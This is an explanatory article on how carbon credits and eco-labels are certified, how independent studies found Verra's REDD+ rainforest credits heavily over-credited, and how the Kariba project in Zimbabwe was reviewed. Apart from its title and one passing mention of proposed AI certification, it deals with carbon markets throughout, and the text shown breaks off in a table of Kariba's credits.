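# Failures of carbon offset standards and eco-label certification, and their lessons for certifying AI safety

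## How carbon credits and eco-labels are certified

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Credits serve as offsets when a company buys them to compensate for its own emissions. An eco-label, such as the blue fish on a packet of frozen cod, is a mark showing that a certifier has judged a product or its producer to meet an environmental standard. Buyers have no practical way to inspect a forest project or a fish stock themselves, so they rely on a chain of mostly private organisations to do it.

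*Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026) reports that nearly 6,000 companies bought credits for voluntary climate pledges in 2023. Other buyers, such as those in California's cap-and-trade programme, have a legal limit on their emissions and may use credits to cover part of those emissions. The government decides which credits count in that programme, but the voluntary market has no central regulator.

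Bills now propose a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would license private organisations to certify AI developers, whose safety precautions are hard for outsiders to check. Carbon markets and eco-labels provide several decades of evidence on how reliable such certificates are.

### A forest credit, from application to sale

Certification involves five parties. The first is the developer who runs a project to earn carbon credits or, for an eco-label, the producer, such as a fishing fleet. A standard-setter writes the rules and issues the credits or licenses the label. A separate firm, the auditor, checks the project or product against those rules, and an accreditation body checks that the auditor is competent to do so. The fifth party is the buyer of the credits or the labelled product.

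Suppose a developer wants credits for protecting a stretch of rainforest. Schemes that pay for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation are called REDD+. Verra, a private organisation in Washington, DC, sets the standards for many of them and runs the largest registry of voluntary credits. The developer first picks a methodology, the rulebook for its type of project, and opens an account, which costs $750 and another $750 every year (Verra, 2026). A project that uses Verra's module for unplanned deforestation also pays $10,000 plus 25 cents a hectare, up to $150,000, for the data behind its baseline.

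In Verra's project lifecycle, the developer's side then selects a firm to audit the project. The developer normally pays the firm too, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Voluntary Carbon Offsets* (2026). The Carbon Offset Guide, a reference work for credit buyers, calls this an inherent conflict of interest. The firm must be accredited under ISO 14065, an international standard for bodies that verify environmental information, by an organisation such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Verra must also approve the firm, and charges it $5,000 a year to audit under one programme.

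Before registration, the auditor validates the project by confirming that the plan meets the rules. Later, after the developer has monitored the forest for some period, the auditor verifies the results, usually by visiting the site and checking samples of the data. Verra's staff review the paperwork each time and send queries back to the auditor. The public has 30 days to comment near the start of the process. The developer pays Verra $1,500 at listing, $3,750 at registration and $5,000 at each verification. Half of each verification fee is an advance on the levy that follows.

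That levy is 23 cents for each tonne the developer claims, even if Verra approves fewer. If a developer asks for 100,000 credits and Verra approves only 50,000, the levy is still $23,000. Verra therefore loses no levy revenue by reducing a claim, though it earns more when developers claim more.

Verra then puts the credits, each with a serial number, into the developer's account. The sale usually takes place outside the registry, through a private contract or an exchange, and the buyer pays the developer or a trader in between. Moving a credit to another account costs 2 cents, and so does retiring it. Retiring a credit means using it for a climate claim and permanently removing it from trade.

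### A fish label

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) owns the blue fish label. A fishery that wants to use it hires an assessment firm and pays for the assessment. Verra told the climate news outlet Drilled that in environmental certification the party seeking the certificate typically pays for the audit. SCS Global Services, which is also on Verra's list of approved carbon auditors, says in *Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) Certification* that its assessors examine the health of the stock, the fishery's environmental impacts and the quality of its management. Here too, an accreditation body oversees the assessors.

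Before a packet of fish can carry the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label, the fishery must be certified, and the companies that process and pack the fish must keep it apart from uncertified fish. Assessors check this separation under a second MSC standard, for chain of custody. The brand that sells the packet then signs a licence. According to the MSC, the brand pays an annual fee of £160 to £1,600, depending on how much certified seafood it handles, and royalties that start at 0.5% of the net wholesale value of what it sells under the label. A brand with £2 million of labelled sales would owe £10,000 in royalties at that starting rate, plus an annual fee of £1,600.

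Verra takes most of its fees from project developers, based on the volume of credits they claim, while the MSC collects royalties from companies that use its label, based on the volume of labelled seafood they sell.

### Why the buyer depends on the certificate

Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality is hard to judge before purchase and stays hidden afterwards. In *Improving Carbon Credit Markets*, Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues (2026) compare carbon credits to medical services, where a patient may never learn whether a procedure was necessary. Buyers of most goods can recognise a bad purchase, which hurts the seller's reputation. The owner of a retired credit has a registry entry and the right to make a claim about a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nothing that happens later will show whether that tonne was actually avoided or removed. Eco-labelled cod is similar,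 since people who eat it can tell whether it is fresh but learn nothing about the fish stock it came from.

Buyers of carbon credits may also not mind if the carbon figure is inflated. Trishant Dev of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi told Drilled that a customer would protest if a shopkeeper sold two kilos of potatoes as five, but an inflated carbon figure suits everyone in the transaction.

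Delacote and colleagues describe the obstacles facing a buyer who tries to investigate a project directly. The published boundaries of many projects are missing or wrong, and there is often no information on the reference area, the land a project selects to predict how much forest it would otherwise have lost. Rating agencies sell assessments of single projects, but their methods are proprietary and they often keep the ratings from the public. Prices are also a poor guide because the lowest-quality credits can cost more than the highest-quality ones, which suggests that many buyers either cannot tell the difference or do not care.

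### Two kinds of claim

Eco-labels and carbon credits pass through much the same chain of organisations. The certifier of a label attests that a product or producer meets a threshold, while the certifier of a credit attests that a project has made an outcome better than it would otherwise have been.

An eco-label certifies a fishery's condition, so a fishery that was in excellent shape before eco-labels existed still deserves one. Carbon credits for protecting a forest also depend on what would have happened without them, so a forest that nobody was ever going to cut down deserves none, whatever its condition.

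The threshold claim is about the actual state of a fish stock. Counting fish is difficult and the counts have wide margins of error, but a second team can survey the same stock again. The claim behind a carbon credit compares what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. A counterfactual can be estimated but, as Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets*, it can't be observed, even on a careful site visit.

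The same article gives the example of an oil refinery under an emissions limit that buys a credit from a forest owner who has agreed to reduce or delay a timber harvest. The refinery may then pollute more. If the owner would have left the trees standing anyway, nothing offsets the extra pollution, and total emissions are higher than if the refinery had been unable to buy the credit and had cut its own emissions.

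Carbon credits also involve a threshold, because the standard-setter must approve or reject each project. The Carbon Offset Guide gives a hypothetical example in which projects are scored out of 100 and all those above 50 receive credits. A buyer whose project scored 51 would hold the same certificate as one whose project scored 95.

### Baselines, additionality and deductions

A project's baseline is the counterfactual it officially uses to calculate its credits. Most of the trouble with credits comes from differences between the baseline and what would actually have happened without the project. For some projects the difference is small. When a landfill operator captures and burns methane, the baseline is fairly plain because the captured gas would otherwise have escaped. It is much harder to estimate how much coal power a new solar farm displaces on an electricity grid, or how much forest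 people would have cleared over the next ten years.

A benefit is additional if it would not have occurred without the credit money. To test for additionality, standard-setters may ask whether the law already requires the activity, whether it would be profitable without credits, whether some other barrier stands in its way, and whether it is common practice in the industry. An activity can stop being additional when the law changes. In 2016 the American Carbon Registry, another standard-setter, began to credit refrigerator makers for replacing certain potent greenhouse gases in their insulation foam. According to the Congressional Research Service, 66 American projects had earned 32 million credits this way by the end of 2025. The registry deactivated its rules for these credits on 31 December 2024, the day before a federal ban on those gases in such foam took effect, because manufacturers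 would then have to make the switch anyway.

Such a clear case is unusual. Often only the developer knows whether credit money tipped the decision, and every developer has a reason to say that it did. Any test will approve some projects that would have happened anyway and reject some that needed the money, but only the first mistake puts worthless credits on the market. The pool of applicants is also shaped by what economists call adverse selection. Selling credits is most attractive to developers who would have gone ahead anyway, or whose baseline is generous, because their credits cost them little or nothing to produce.

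Credits also need a deduction for leakage, which is a rise in emissions elsewhere that the project causes, for instance when loggers kept out of one forest move to the next. Leakage is hard to measure, and Delacote and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a quarter of projects have any projected leakage deducted.

Permanence is the requirement that the carbon stay out of the atmosphere. Roughly a quarter of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be there in hundreds or even thousands of years, but a forest can burn and release its carbon at any time. Standard-setters accept less than strict permanence. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025), for example, defines storage as durable if the carbon is likely to stay put for at least 40 years. To cover losses, each forest project contributes a share of its credits to a buffer pool, a common reserve that nobody may trade and that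 works as a kind of mutual insurance. After a fire, the standard-setter cancels credits from the pool to make up for the lost carbon.

For a project that protects forest, the calculation comes down to this:

**credits = (baseline forest loss − observed forest loss) × carbon per hectare − deductions**

The general definition of a credit in ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles* (2024) has the same form, a difference from a baseline scenario with an adjustment for leakage. (ICVCM is the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which assesses the standard-setters' rules.)

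Suppose a project's baseline predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares of forest a year. Satellite images show a loss of 300 hectares in a year, and without the project the loss would have been 400. The developer gets credit for saving 700 hectares, although the project saved 100. The over-crediting ratio is the certified benefit divided by an independent researcher's best estimate of the real benefit, which in this case is 7.

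Suppose that each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the standard-setter deducts 10% for leakage, and that 20% of the remainder goes to the buffer pool. The developer can then sell 252,000 credits for the year, where a correct baseline would have yielded 36,000. At $9 each, the average price of forestry and land-use credits in 2024, that is about $2.3 million instead of $324,000. The deductions don't correct the error, because they reduce both figures by the same proportion. The buffer pool also takes its credits from the same inflated batch, so it insures against less loss than it appears to.

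The ratio of 7 may seem surprising when the baseline was only two and a half times too high. The reason is that the observed loss comes off both numbers, so the ratio also depends on how much the project achieved. With the baseline still at 1,000 hectares and the true counterfactual at 400, other outcomes would look like this:

| Observed loss (hectares) | Hectares credited | Hectares saved | Over-crediting ratio |
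|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 700 | 100 | 7 |
| 390 | 610 | 10 | 61 |
| 400 | 600 | 0 | undefined |

In every row the excess is 600 hectares, the difference between the baseline and the loss that would have occurred without the project. The developer in the last row achieved nothing but still receives credits for those 600 hectares. An auditor could confirm the observed loss exactly and still miss the error. Finding it requires a better estimate of the 400 hectares, usually from similar forests that had no project, and the ratio is only as reliable as that estimate.

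## Verra's rainforest credits: what independent studies found

Several teams of researchers have used similar forests without a project to estimate how much deforestation would have occurred without Verra's REDD+ projects. They use different methods and often disagree about individual projects, but their overall results are much closer. They estimate that between about 6% and 13% of the credits represent a real reduction in deforestation.

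### How the projects set their baselines

Verra's first generation of REDD+ projects used one of four methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). All four followed the same basic steps. The developer picked a reference area, used satellite images to measure how fast it had lost forest over the previous decade or so, and put the result into a model that forecast losses in the project's own forest. That forecast became the baseline, usually for ten years. In January 2023 Verra said developers now had to reassess the baseline every six years, except in Peru.

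*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the four methodologies and shows that their rules left a good deal to the developer. Under VM0006 and VM0015, the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation could differ by up to 10% from the range in the project area, and under VM0007 by up to 20%. VM0009 did not define how similar the two areas had to be. The deforestation forecast could be a simple average of past losses, a line or curve fitted to them or, under VM0007, a figure tied to population growth.

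Suppose yearly forest loss in a reference area rose steadily from 100 to 200 hectares over ten years. A developer who forecasts from the average of 150 hectares a year gets a baseline of 1,500 hectares for the next decade. A developer who extends the trend in a straight line gets about 2,600. VM0007 and VM0015 allowed both kinds of forecast.

Developers seem to have used this freedom. Swinfield and colleagues cite research showing that developers picked the approved methodologies that gave higher estimates. Their own comparison is consistent with this, since for most projects another approved methodology, or the same one with different settings, could have produced a more credible figure. In four projects, VM0006 gave estimates that did not differ significantly from independent ones.

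Verra had an early warning about VM0015, one of the four methodologies. *The Carbon Con* (2023), an investigation by the journalism group SourceMaterial, reports that a consultant proposed VM0015 in 2008 and that Kyle Holland, an auditor, reviewed it for Verra. Holland warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested an amendment. Verra's final version let developers use either the amendment or the original.

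Credits were calculated by comparing observed forest loss with a predicted baseline. Verra stresses that it issues credits only after a project has delivered its reductions, never based on a developer's prediction, but this is true only of the observed loss.

### Building a synthetic control

Thales West, an environmental geographer at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, worked as a REDD+ developer and auditor before he began to test such baselines. In 2020 he and his colleagues published an evaluation of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. By Verra's count, the evaluation found that only four had slowed forest loss. Government policy in Brazil may explain this result. It cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, so baselines extrapolated from earlier years probably forecast losses that the state was already preventing.

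A larger study followed in the journal *Science*. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 project sites in Cambodia, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Peru, Tanzania and Zambia. None of these countries had seen a national fall in deforestation like Brazil's. For each site the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of similar places without a project. The preprint, West, Wunder and colleagues' *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), describes the procedure:

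1. They scattered 1,000 circles at random across the country, each the size of the project site.
2. They kept the circles that faced about the same pressure. As a measure of pressure they took the yearly deforestation, before the project began, in a belt ten kilometres wide around the site. At first they accepted a difference of 10%, and they widened the limit by ten points at a time until they got a usable match.
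3. An algorithm then gave each remaining circle a weight. It chose the weights so that the mixture resembled the project site in features such as slope and tree cover, and so that it had lost forest at the same pace since 2001.
4. As a trial run, they built a control from only the first half of the years before the project and checked it against the second half. A site passed if the gap at the end was below 0.5% of its area.
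5. They compared losses at the site with losses in the control after the project had started, up to 2020.
6. They repeated the exercise for circles that had no project. Any gap there was noise, and a project got credit for a reduction only if its own gap was larger than the noise.

For example, suppose a synthetic control combines three circles, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, that lost 200, 300 and 100 hectares of forest after the project began. The control's loss is the weighted average, 210 hectares. If the project site lost 180 hectares, the project saved 30, regardless of what its developer had forecast.

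Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* (2023) reports that eight of the 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation in the published version of the study. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for the study to recalculate their credits. Their developers expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million, or 6.1%, remained when synthetic controls replaced the baselines. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) adds that 68% of the 89 million came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

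That last group depends on a strict rule. If a project's saving fell within the noise, West and colleagues counted it as zero, which must have wiped out some real but modest savings. The preprint also has a calculation without this rule, in which they averaged the effect over all the projects in a region:

| Region | Average saving (hectares a year) | Average baseline loss (hectares a year) | Saving as a share of the baseline |
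|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 686 | 3,661 | 19% |
| Congo, Tanzania and Zambia | 412 | 2,700 | 15% |
| Colombia | 49 | 2,550 | 2% |

None of the three savings was clearly distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, they are an improvement, but a far smaller one than the baselines implied.

### Where "more than 90%" came from

Most people heard of this research through the press. On 18 January 2023, seven months before the *Science* article, the Guardian reported that more than 90% of rainforest offsets from the biggest provider were worthless. The Guardian had spent nine months on the investigation with the German weekly Die Zeit and SourceMaterial.

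The journalists calculated the 94% figure themselves. They used estimates of avoided deforestation for 29 projects, 12 from West's Brazilian study and 17 from the preprint, to work out how many credits each project should have received. They then compared this with the number each had received over the same period, according to Verra's database. SourceMaterial reports that 5.5 million of 95 million credits, or 6%, were real, which leaves 94% worthless. The 6.1% in *Science* comes from a different calculation, which excludes Brazil and divides by the credits that developers expected rather than those that Verra issued.

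The journalists also used a study with more positive results, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It compared 40 projects with matched pixels, small squares of forest with similar features elsewhere in the same country. Deforestation in the projects was 47% lower over the first five years. From these data the journalists calculated that 32 of the projects had exaggerated their avoided deforestation by 406% on average, and that only six had not overstated it.

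A project can nearly halve deforestation and still deserve few of its credits if little forest was being lost to begin with. The 47% reduction West and colleagues found reflects annual forest losses of roughly 0.2% in the projects and 0.4% in the matched areas. In a forest of 100,000 hectares, that difference is a saving of 200 hectares a year. If the baseline had forecast a loss of 1%, the developer would have claimed a saving of 800 hectares. The University of Cambridge's *Protecting tropical forests through carbon finance can work* notes that most of the 40 projects were in regions without an imminent threat of large-scale clearing. Together, the 40 projects spared about 13,000 hectares a year, and seven projects in high-deforestation regions accounted for 74% of that.

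Verra complained that the journalists had not published their calculations and had left out seven of West's 36 projects without properly explaining why. It also objected that, when analysing the Cambridge data, they had compared results with the developers' early predictions instead of the credits issued. The complaint about transparency is fair, because readers could not reproduce the 94% figure from what the Guardian printed. Later researchers published their methods and reached broadly similar totals.

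### The case against the *Science* study

Verra responded to the *Science* article immediately with *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) attacked the article in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and wanted it retracted or heavily revised. Five of the eleven authors worked for Space Intelligence, a company that sells data for finding, screening and monitoring such projects. Another was an unpaid member of an advisory group at Verra. The rest came from universities, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the charity Conservation International. The authors declared these interests and denied that they had affected the analysis. Whatever the effect of those interests, most of the objections can be checked against the numbers.

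#### Satellite data

West and colleagues measured forest loss with Global Forest Change, a worldwide dataset from the University of Maryland. Its makers warn users not to estimate areas by simply counting its pixels. Mitchard and colleagues work out what errors in the data would do to the result. Suppose that the data pick up only part of the real clearing (the detection rate) and also mark some standing forest as cleared (the false-alarm rate). If both rates are the same in the project and in its control, then:

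**apparent saving = true saving × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

For the humid tropics, the rates are 83% and 0.2%, so a true saving of 100 hectares shows up as 83 hectares. Mitchard and colleagues put the rates at 19% and 8% for the drier forests of southern Africa, where the same saving shows up as 11 hectares.

The algebra is right, and the effect would be drastic in dry woodland, but it makes little difference to the 6.1% figure. All the savings in that figure come from Peru, Colombia and Cambodia, and correcting them at the humid-tropics rates gives about 7.4%. The three Tanzanian projects, which lie in the drier zone, accounted for only 2.4% of the expected credits, so counting all of those credits as real savings would add at most 2.4 percentage points.

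Verra also pointed out, as did Mitchard and colleagues, that the Maryland team had changed its detection method during the study period, which could make the data show a difference between a project and its control area that wasn't real. West told Inside Climate News that his team had dealt with this before publication by dropping some control areas, and that the conclusions were slightly stronger as a result.

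#### Poor matches

Step 2 of the procedure allowed circles anywhere in the country, and some of the comparisons look odd. One Congolese project protects dense rainforest that lay entirely inside logging concessions. Three of its four control areas were savanna woodland, the fourth was rainforest more than 600 kilometres away, and none had a logging concession. Verra noted that some synthetic controls for projects on Colombia's Pacific side used areas in the Amazon, and that two projects each had a control made of only one circle.

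Neither the distance to roads, which one review ranks as the most important driver of deforestation, nor population and wealth were among the features matched. Mitchard and colleagues also found that over 80% of the sites had a control with less deforestation in the surrounding belt. If the controls were under less pressure than the projects, the method would understate what the projects achieved. This is the most worrying of the objections, because correcting the arithmetic can't repair it. (The Congolese project itself had no influence on the 6.1%, as it was not among those in the credit calculation.)

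#### Validation tests

The limit of 0.5% of a site's area in step 4 was generous. About a third of the sites had lost less than 0.5% of their area in all the years before the project, so for those sites a control could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests. One required the largest gap during the trial period to stay below 20% of the site's own forest loss, and the other compared the control's errors in the trial period with its errors in the years used to build it. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one test. The 20% limit is partly subjective, because the critics chose it when it seemed to keep the matches that looked good by eye. Still, some of the failures were very poor fits.

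The results were also unstable. When Mitchard and colleagues left out the filter in step 2, seven sites switched between less and more deforestation than their control. The biggest was a Colombian project with 31 million of the 89 million expected credits. It had lost 7,000 hectares less than its control with the filter, and 2,500 hectares more without it. This reversal seriously undermines any conclusion about whether the project worked, but it matters less for the size of the over-crediting, because the project's baseline had forecast a loss of about 94,000 hectares.

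#### Arithmetic

Mitchard and colleagues found two errors in how West and colleagues converted saved forest into credits. West and colleagues divided by the 89 million credits that developers expected, although Verra had issued only 65 million. They also included forest losses from before the projects in the baselines, which made each hectare saved seem worth too few credits. Correcting the second error raises the number of real credits from 5.4 to 6.4 million. With both errors corrected, the share of credits that are real rises from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues themselves call "still far from 100%".

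Verra also compared West's verdicts with those of Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, whose study it considered moderately reliable. By its count, the two teams disagreed on 14 of the 22 projects that both had examined. They disagreed partly because the criteria differed. West and colleagues asked whether a reduction could be distinguished from noise, while Verra counted any lower rate in Guizar-Coutiño's data as a success. Even so, it would be unwise to condemn or defend a particular project based on one such study.

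Verra also argued that a synthetic control is no better in principle than a developer's baseline, because researchers must also make choices and could pick convenient ones. They could, but unlike developers, they don't earn more when the calculation yields more credits. Robert Nasi of the research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF, who was not involved in the dispute, told Mongabay that nobody could make such predictions perfectly, but that the study had shown the existing baseline methods to be "even less correct".

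### What later evaluations found

The objections left open whether other projects, controls and satellite data would give a different total. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries, about twice as many projects as West and colleagues studied. Some projects had several units, making 66 units in all. According to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, 21 units had significantly less deforestation than expected and 11 had more than their controls. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* (2025) reports that the baseline for 35% of the projects was ten times as high as the researchers' own estimate.

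By the end of 2022, Verra had issued up to 228 million credits to the 48 projects with public data. Tang and colleagues estimated that about 35 million of these represented real reductions. iDiv gives the share as 13.2% of tradable credits, but 35 out of 228 is nearer 15%, and iDiv doesn't explain the difference in its summary. The larger sample answers the complaint that West and colleagues had studied too few projects, but it can't settle the argument about satellite data because both studies used the same Maryland dataset.

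Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects, or 45% of all those that had produced credits by 2020. The evaluations used three forest datasets. Some compared whole sites, and others compared small plots or single pixels, which Mitchard and colleagues had suggested as a better approach. On average across the evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation. In total, however, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The mean over-crediting ratio for a single project was 4.1.

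The overall ratio of claimed to estimated savings (10.7) is higher than the mean of the projects' individual ratios (4.1), mostly because of a few large projects. For example, if one project claims 100 hectares and saves 50, and another claims 10,000 and saves 500, their ratios are 2 and 20, with a mean of 11. Their overall ratio is 10,100 to 550, or about 18. Without the nine biggest issuers, the overall ratio for the real projects falls to about 4.0. The overall ratio also includes eight projects with no estimated saving, which the mean leaves out because their ratios are undefined. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more than they claimed.

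The studies' underlying results are closer than their headline conclusions, which were that most projects had failed (West and colleagues) and that most had worked (Swinfield and colleagues). Swinfield and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction in deforestation in 12 (29%) of the 42 projects for which they could calculate a confidence interval. West and colleagues found one at 31% of sites, and Tang and colleagues in 32% of units, though the three teams did not define significance in the same way. Many projects appear to have saved a little forest, often too little to distinguish from chance in a single study.

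| Evaluation | Projects in the calculation | Share of claims judged real |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6.1% of expected credits |
| The same, corrected by Mitchard and colleagues | 18 | 9.8% of issued credits |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 13.2% of tradable credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | about 9% of avoided deforestation |

The four rows are not independent, because West and Guizar-Coutiño are also co-authors of the Swinfield study. Of the six evaluations in that study, two are West's, two are Guizar-Coutiño's and one is the Cambridge team's own, so only the one by Tang and colleagues came entirely from outside the group. An unmeasured difference between project forests and control forests could also bias the results of every method at once. Swinfield and colleagues cite an analysis showing that, to overturn the finding of over-crediting, such a difference would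 need an effect several times as large as that of the most influential factor measured.

### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues also directly tested the general form of the satellite objection, that worldwide datasets miss clearings that the developers' own, locally tuned images pick up. If so, a worldwide dataset should show less deforestation than the developers reported for the same forest. For 36 projects, the researchers compared the developers' figures with an EU dataset on tropical moist forests. The median loss was higher in the EU data, at 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% in the developers' reports. Under a narrower definition of deforestation that ignores short-lived disturbances, the two no longer differed significantly.

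The test covers only land inside the projects, because developers rarely reported measured losses for their reference areas. It also does not directly assess the Maryland dataset that West and colleagues had used, but it does show that over-crediting is not peculiar to that dataset, since three of the six evaluations relied on the EU data.

The researchers also examined the reference areas, which they could map for 17 projects. On average, these areas were easier to reach than the project forests and had less forest at the start. At one Peruvian project, the reference area lay right outside the boundary. Travel to the nearest health centre, which the study used as a proxy for market access, took about 14 hours on average from the reference area and almost 26 hours from the project forest. Trees initially covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. The matched control pixels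 for this project, though scattered across Peru, were much more like the project than the reference area was in every feature measured. Mitchard and colleagues, like Verra, had defended nearby reference areas because they expected local conditions to be similar.

Swinfield and colleagues then tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the excess for the same 17 projects. They started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its components one at a time with those the developers had used, until they reached the certified figure.

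| Ingredient replaced | Avoided deforestation (% of forest a year) | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | |
| Loss inside the project, as the developer measured it | 0.20 | +2% |
| The developer's reference area in place of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Loss in the reference area, adjusted to the developers' way of measuring | 0.35 | −37% |
| The developer's forecast (certified figure) | 0.95 | +78% |

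Reference areas and forecasts together account for 135% of the excess because the step between them is negative. That step assumes that the developers' images detected about 0.58 times as much forest loss as the EU data in the reference areas, as they did inside the projects. Nobody had the developers' measurements for the reference areas to check this. If the assumption holds, the reference areas would have looked less threatened to the developers than they do in the EU data, and the forecasts must have made up the difference. Without that step, the forecasts account for about 40% of the excess instead of 78%.

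The 78% is also a remainder that includes whatever the earlier steps didn't explain. With only 17 projects, most of the steps were not statistically significant. It seems safe to say that both the choice of reference area and the forecasting inflated the baselines, but how much each contributed is far less certain.

### Verra's replacement, VM0048

Verra published a new methodology, VM0048, on 27 November 2023 and took over the management of baselines, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Outside data firms with no stake in the number of credits now measure deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over five or six years. The average yearly loss becomes the forecast for the jurisdiction, and a map of deforestation risk determines how much of that forecast loss each project may count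 in its baseline. Developers can therefore no longer choose a reference area or pick whichever of the four old methodologies gives the best result.

The baseline is still a forecast, and it will be right only if the causes of deforestation stay the same. A new road, a drought or a change of government can alter them within a few years. Swinfield and colleagues report that in jurisdictions without projects, measured deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors are unlikely to cancel out over many projects, because developers can choose when and where to enrol, and projects are most profitable where past losses were high and local people expect them to fall. The risk maps also forecast where in the jurisdiction the clearing will happen.

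Swinfield and colleagues would rather have standard-setters calculate the baseline afterwards, from what happened in matched forests during the same years. Developers would not have to wait longer for their credits, since Verra already issues them only after monitoring, but they would know less in advance about how many they would get. West and colleagues also see practical difficulties: some projects have no good match, someone might clear forest in a control area to make a project look better, and a long-running project may outlast its controls. Verra already uses this approach for some projects that improve the management of North American forests. In 2023 it considered the approach unsuitable for REDD+ because matching points inside and outside a project are hard to find.

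VM0048 has been slow to come into use. Verra published the first provisional maps, for three Brazilian states, in December 2024. The price-reporting agency Fastmarkets found in *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* (2025) that none of the 13 maps originally planned was yet final. In April 2026 the first credits were about to be issued, according to the ratings firm Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026). Verra's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced that the maps for Colombia, Cambodia and the Congolese province of Mai Ndombe were final and that Verra had chosen firms to draw more.

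## The Kariba project: excess credits that nobody had to replace

VM0048 applies to new credits, not to those Verra issued under its four older methodologies. Companies have already used many of the older credits for climate claims. For Kariba, a very large project in Zimbabwe, Verra eventually calculated how many credits it should not have issued, and then had to find someone to replace them.

### Who ran the project and who sold the credits

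The Kariba project began in 2011 and covers almost 2 million acres (about 800,000 hectares) along the southern shore of Lake Kariba. Its developer was Carbon Green Investments (CGI), a Guernsey company run by the Zimbabwean businessman Steve Wentzel. A local partner, Carbon Green Africa, managed the work on site.

CGI hired South Pole, a large Swiss carbon firm, to handle the carbon accounting and sell the credits. South Pole's *Response to Verra’s update on its Section 6 review into Kariba REDD+* (2025) stresses that the firm never owned any part of the project, but it had a large stake in the number of credits. According to Transparency International's *Kariba REDD+ project faces scrutiny after carbon credit integrity concerns*, South Pole put its share of the profits at 25%, but documents show it kept 42%. The Zimbabwean partner kept 30% and local communities got 28%.

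The project used VM0009, one of the four older methodologies, and South Pole prepared the forecast used as its baseline for the first ten years. A higher forecast therefore gave South Pole more credits to sell. Verra issued almost 27 million credits, and Climate Home News (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that they brought in more than $100 million. Buyers included Gucci, Nestlé and the Dutch electricity firm Greenchoice. Trellis' *Volkswagen and TotalEnergies face risks over ‘limbo’ carbon credits* (2025) reports that Volkswagen used more than a million of the credits, at least some of them to call its electric ID. Buzz vans carbon neutral.

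### From press reports to withdrawal

The investigative outlet Follow the Money began publishing articles about Kariba in January 2023. It obtained South Pole's estimate, based on satellite data, that 27 million of the project's credits were not real. In February, South Pole publicly insisted that every credit from the first ten years was valid.

Verra suspended the project and opened a review only on 17 October 2023, after Heidi Blake published an investigation in the New Yorker. By Trellis' account, Blake alleged that South Pole had sold millions of credits for reductions that weren't real. She also looked into where the money had gone. According to *Carbon Green Investments to withdraw the Kariba REDD project from Verra’s registry*, a post on the critical blog reddmonitor, Wentzel told her that there was no paper trail for it and said of his method of moving funds out of Guernsey, "It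 was illegal." South Pole also ended its contracts with CGI that October.

On 30 May 2024, while the review was still going on, Carbon Green Investments announced that it was taking Kariba off Verra's registry. In its press release, the company complained of slow communication, lost access to data and damage to its reputation, and said that the project would move to another programme, which it did not name. Joel Finkelstein, Verra's media director, answered that Verra did not want to facilitate a "clean getaway, leaving others holding the bag", but Verra still let the project leave.

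### Verra's accounts

In September 2025, almost two years after the suspension, Verra published the results of its carbon accounting review. The reference area had lost much less forest than South Pole had forecast. Of the 26.8 million credits issued, 15.2 million (57%) were excess. Auditors had verified another 15.1 million tonnes that the project could not sell, either because Verra had not yet issued credits for them or because the credits had gone into the buffer pool.

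| Part of the verified total | Credits (millions) | What Verra decided |
|---|---|---|
| Issued and not in excess | 11.6 | Remain valid |
| Issued in excess, already retired | 10.3 | Remain valid; CGI asked to buy and cancel replacements |
| Issued in excess, still active | 4.9 | Holders invited to cancel them; CGI asked to replace the rest |
| Verified but never issued | 10.1 | Permanently removed |
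| Held in the buffer pool | 5.0 | Cancelled |
| **Total** | **42.0** | |

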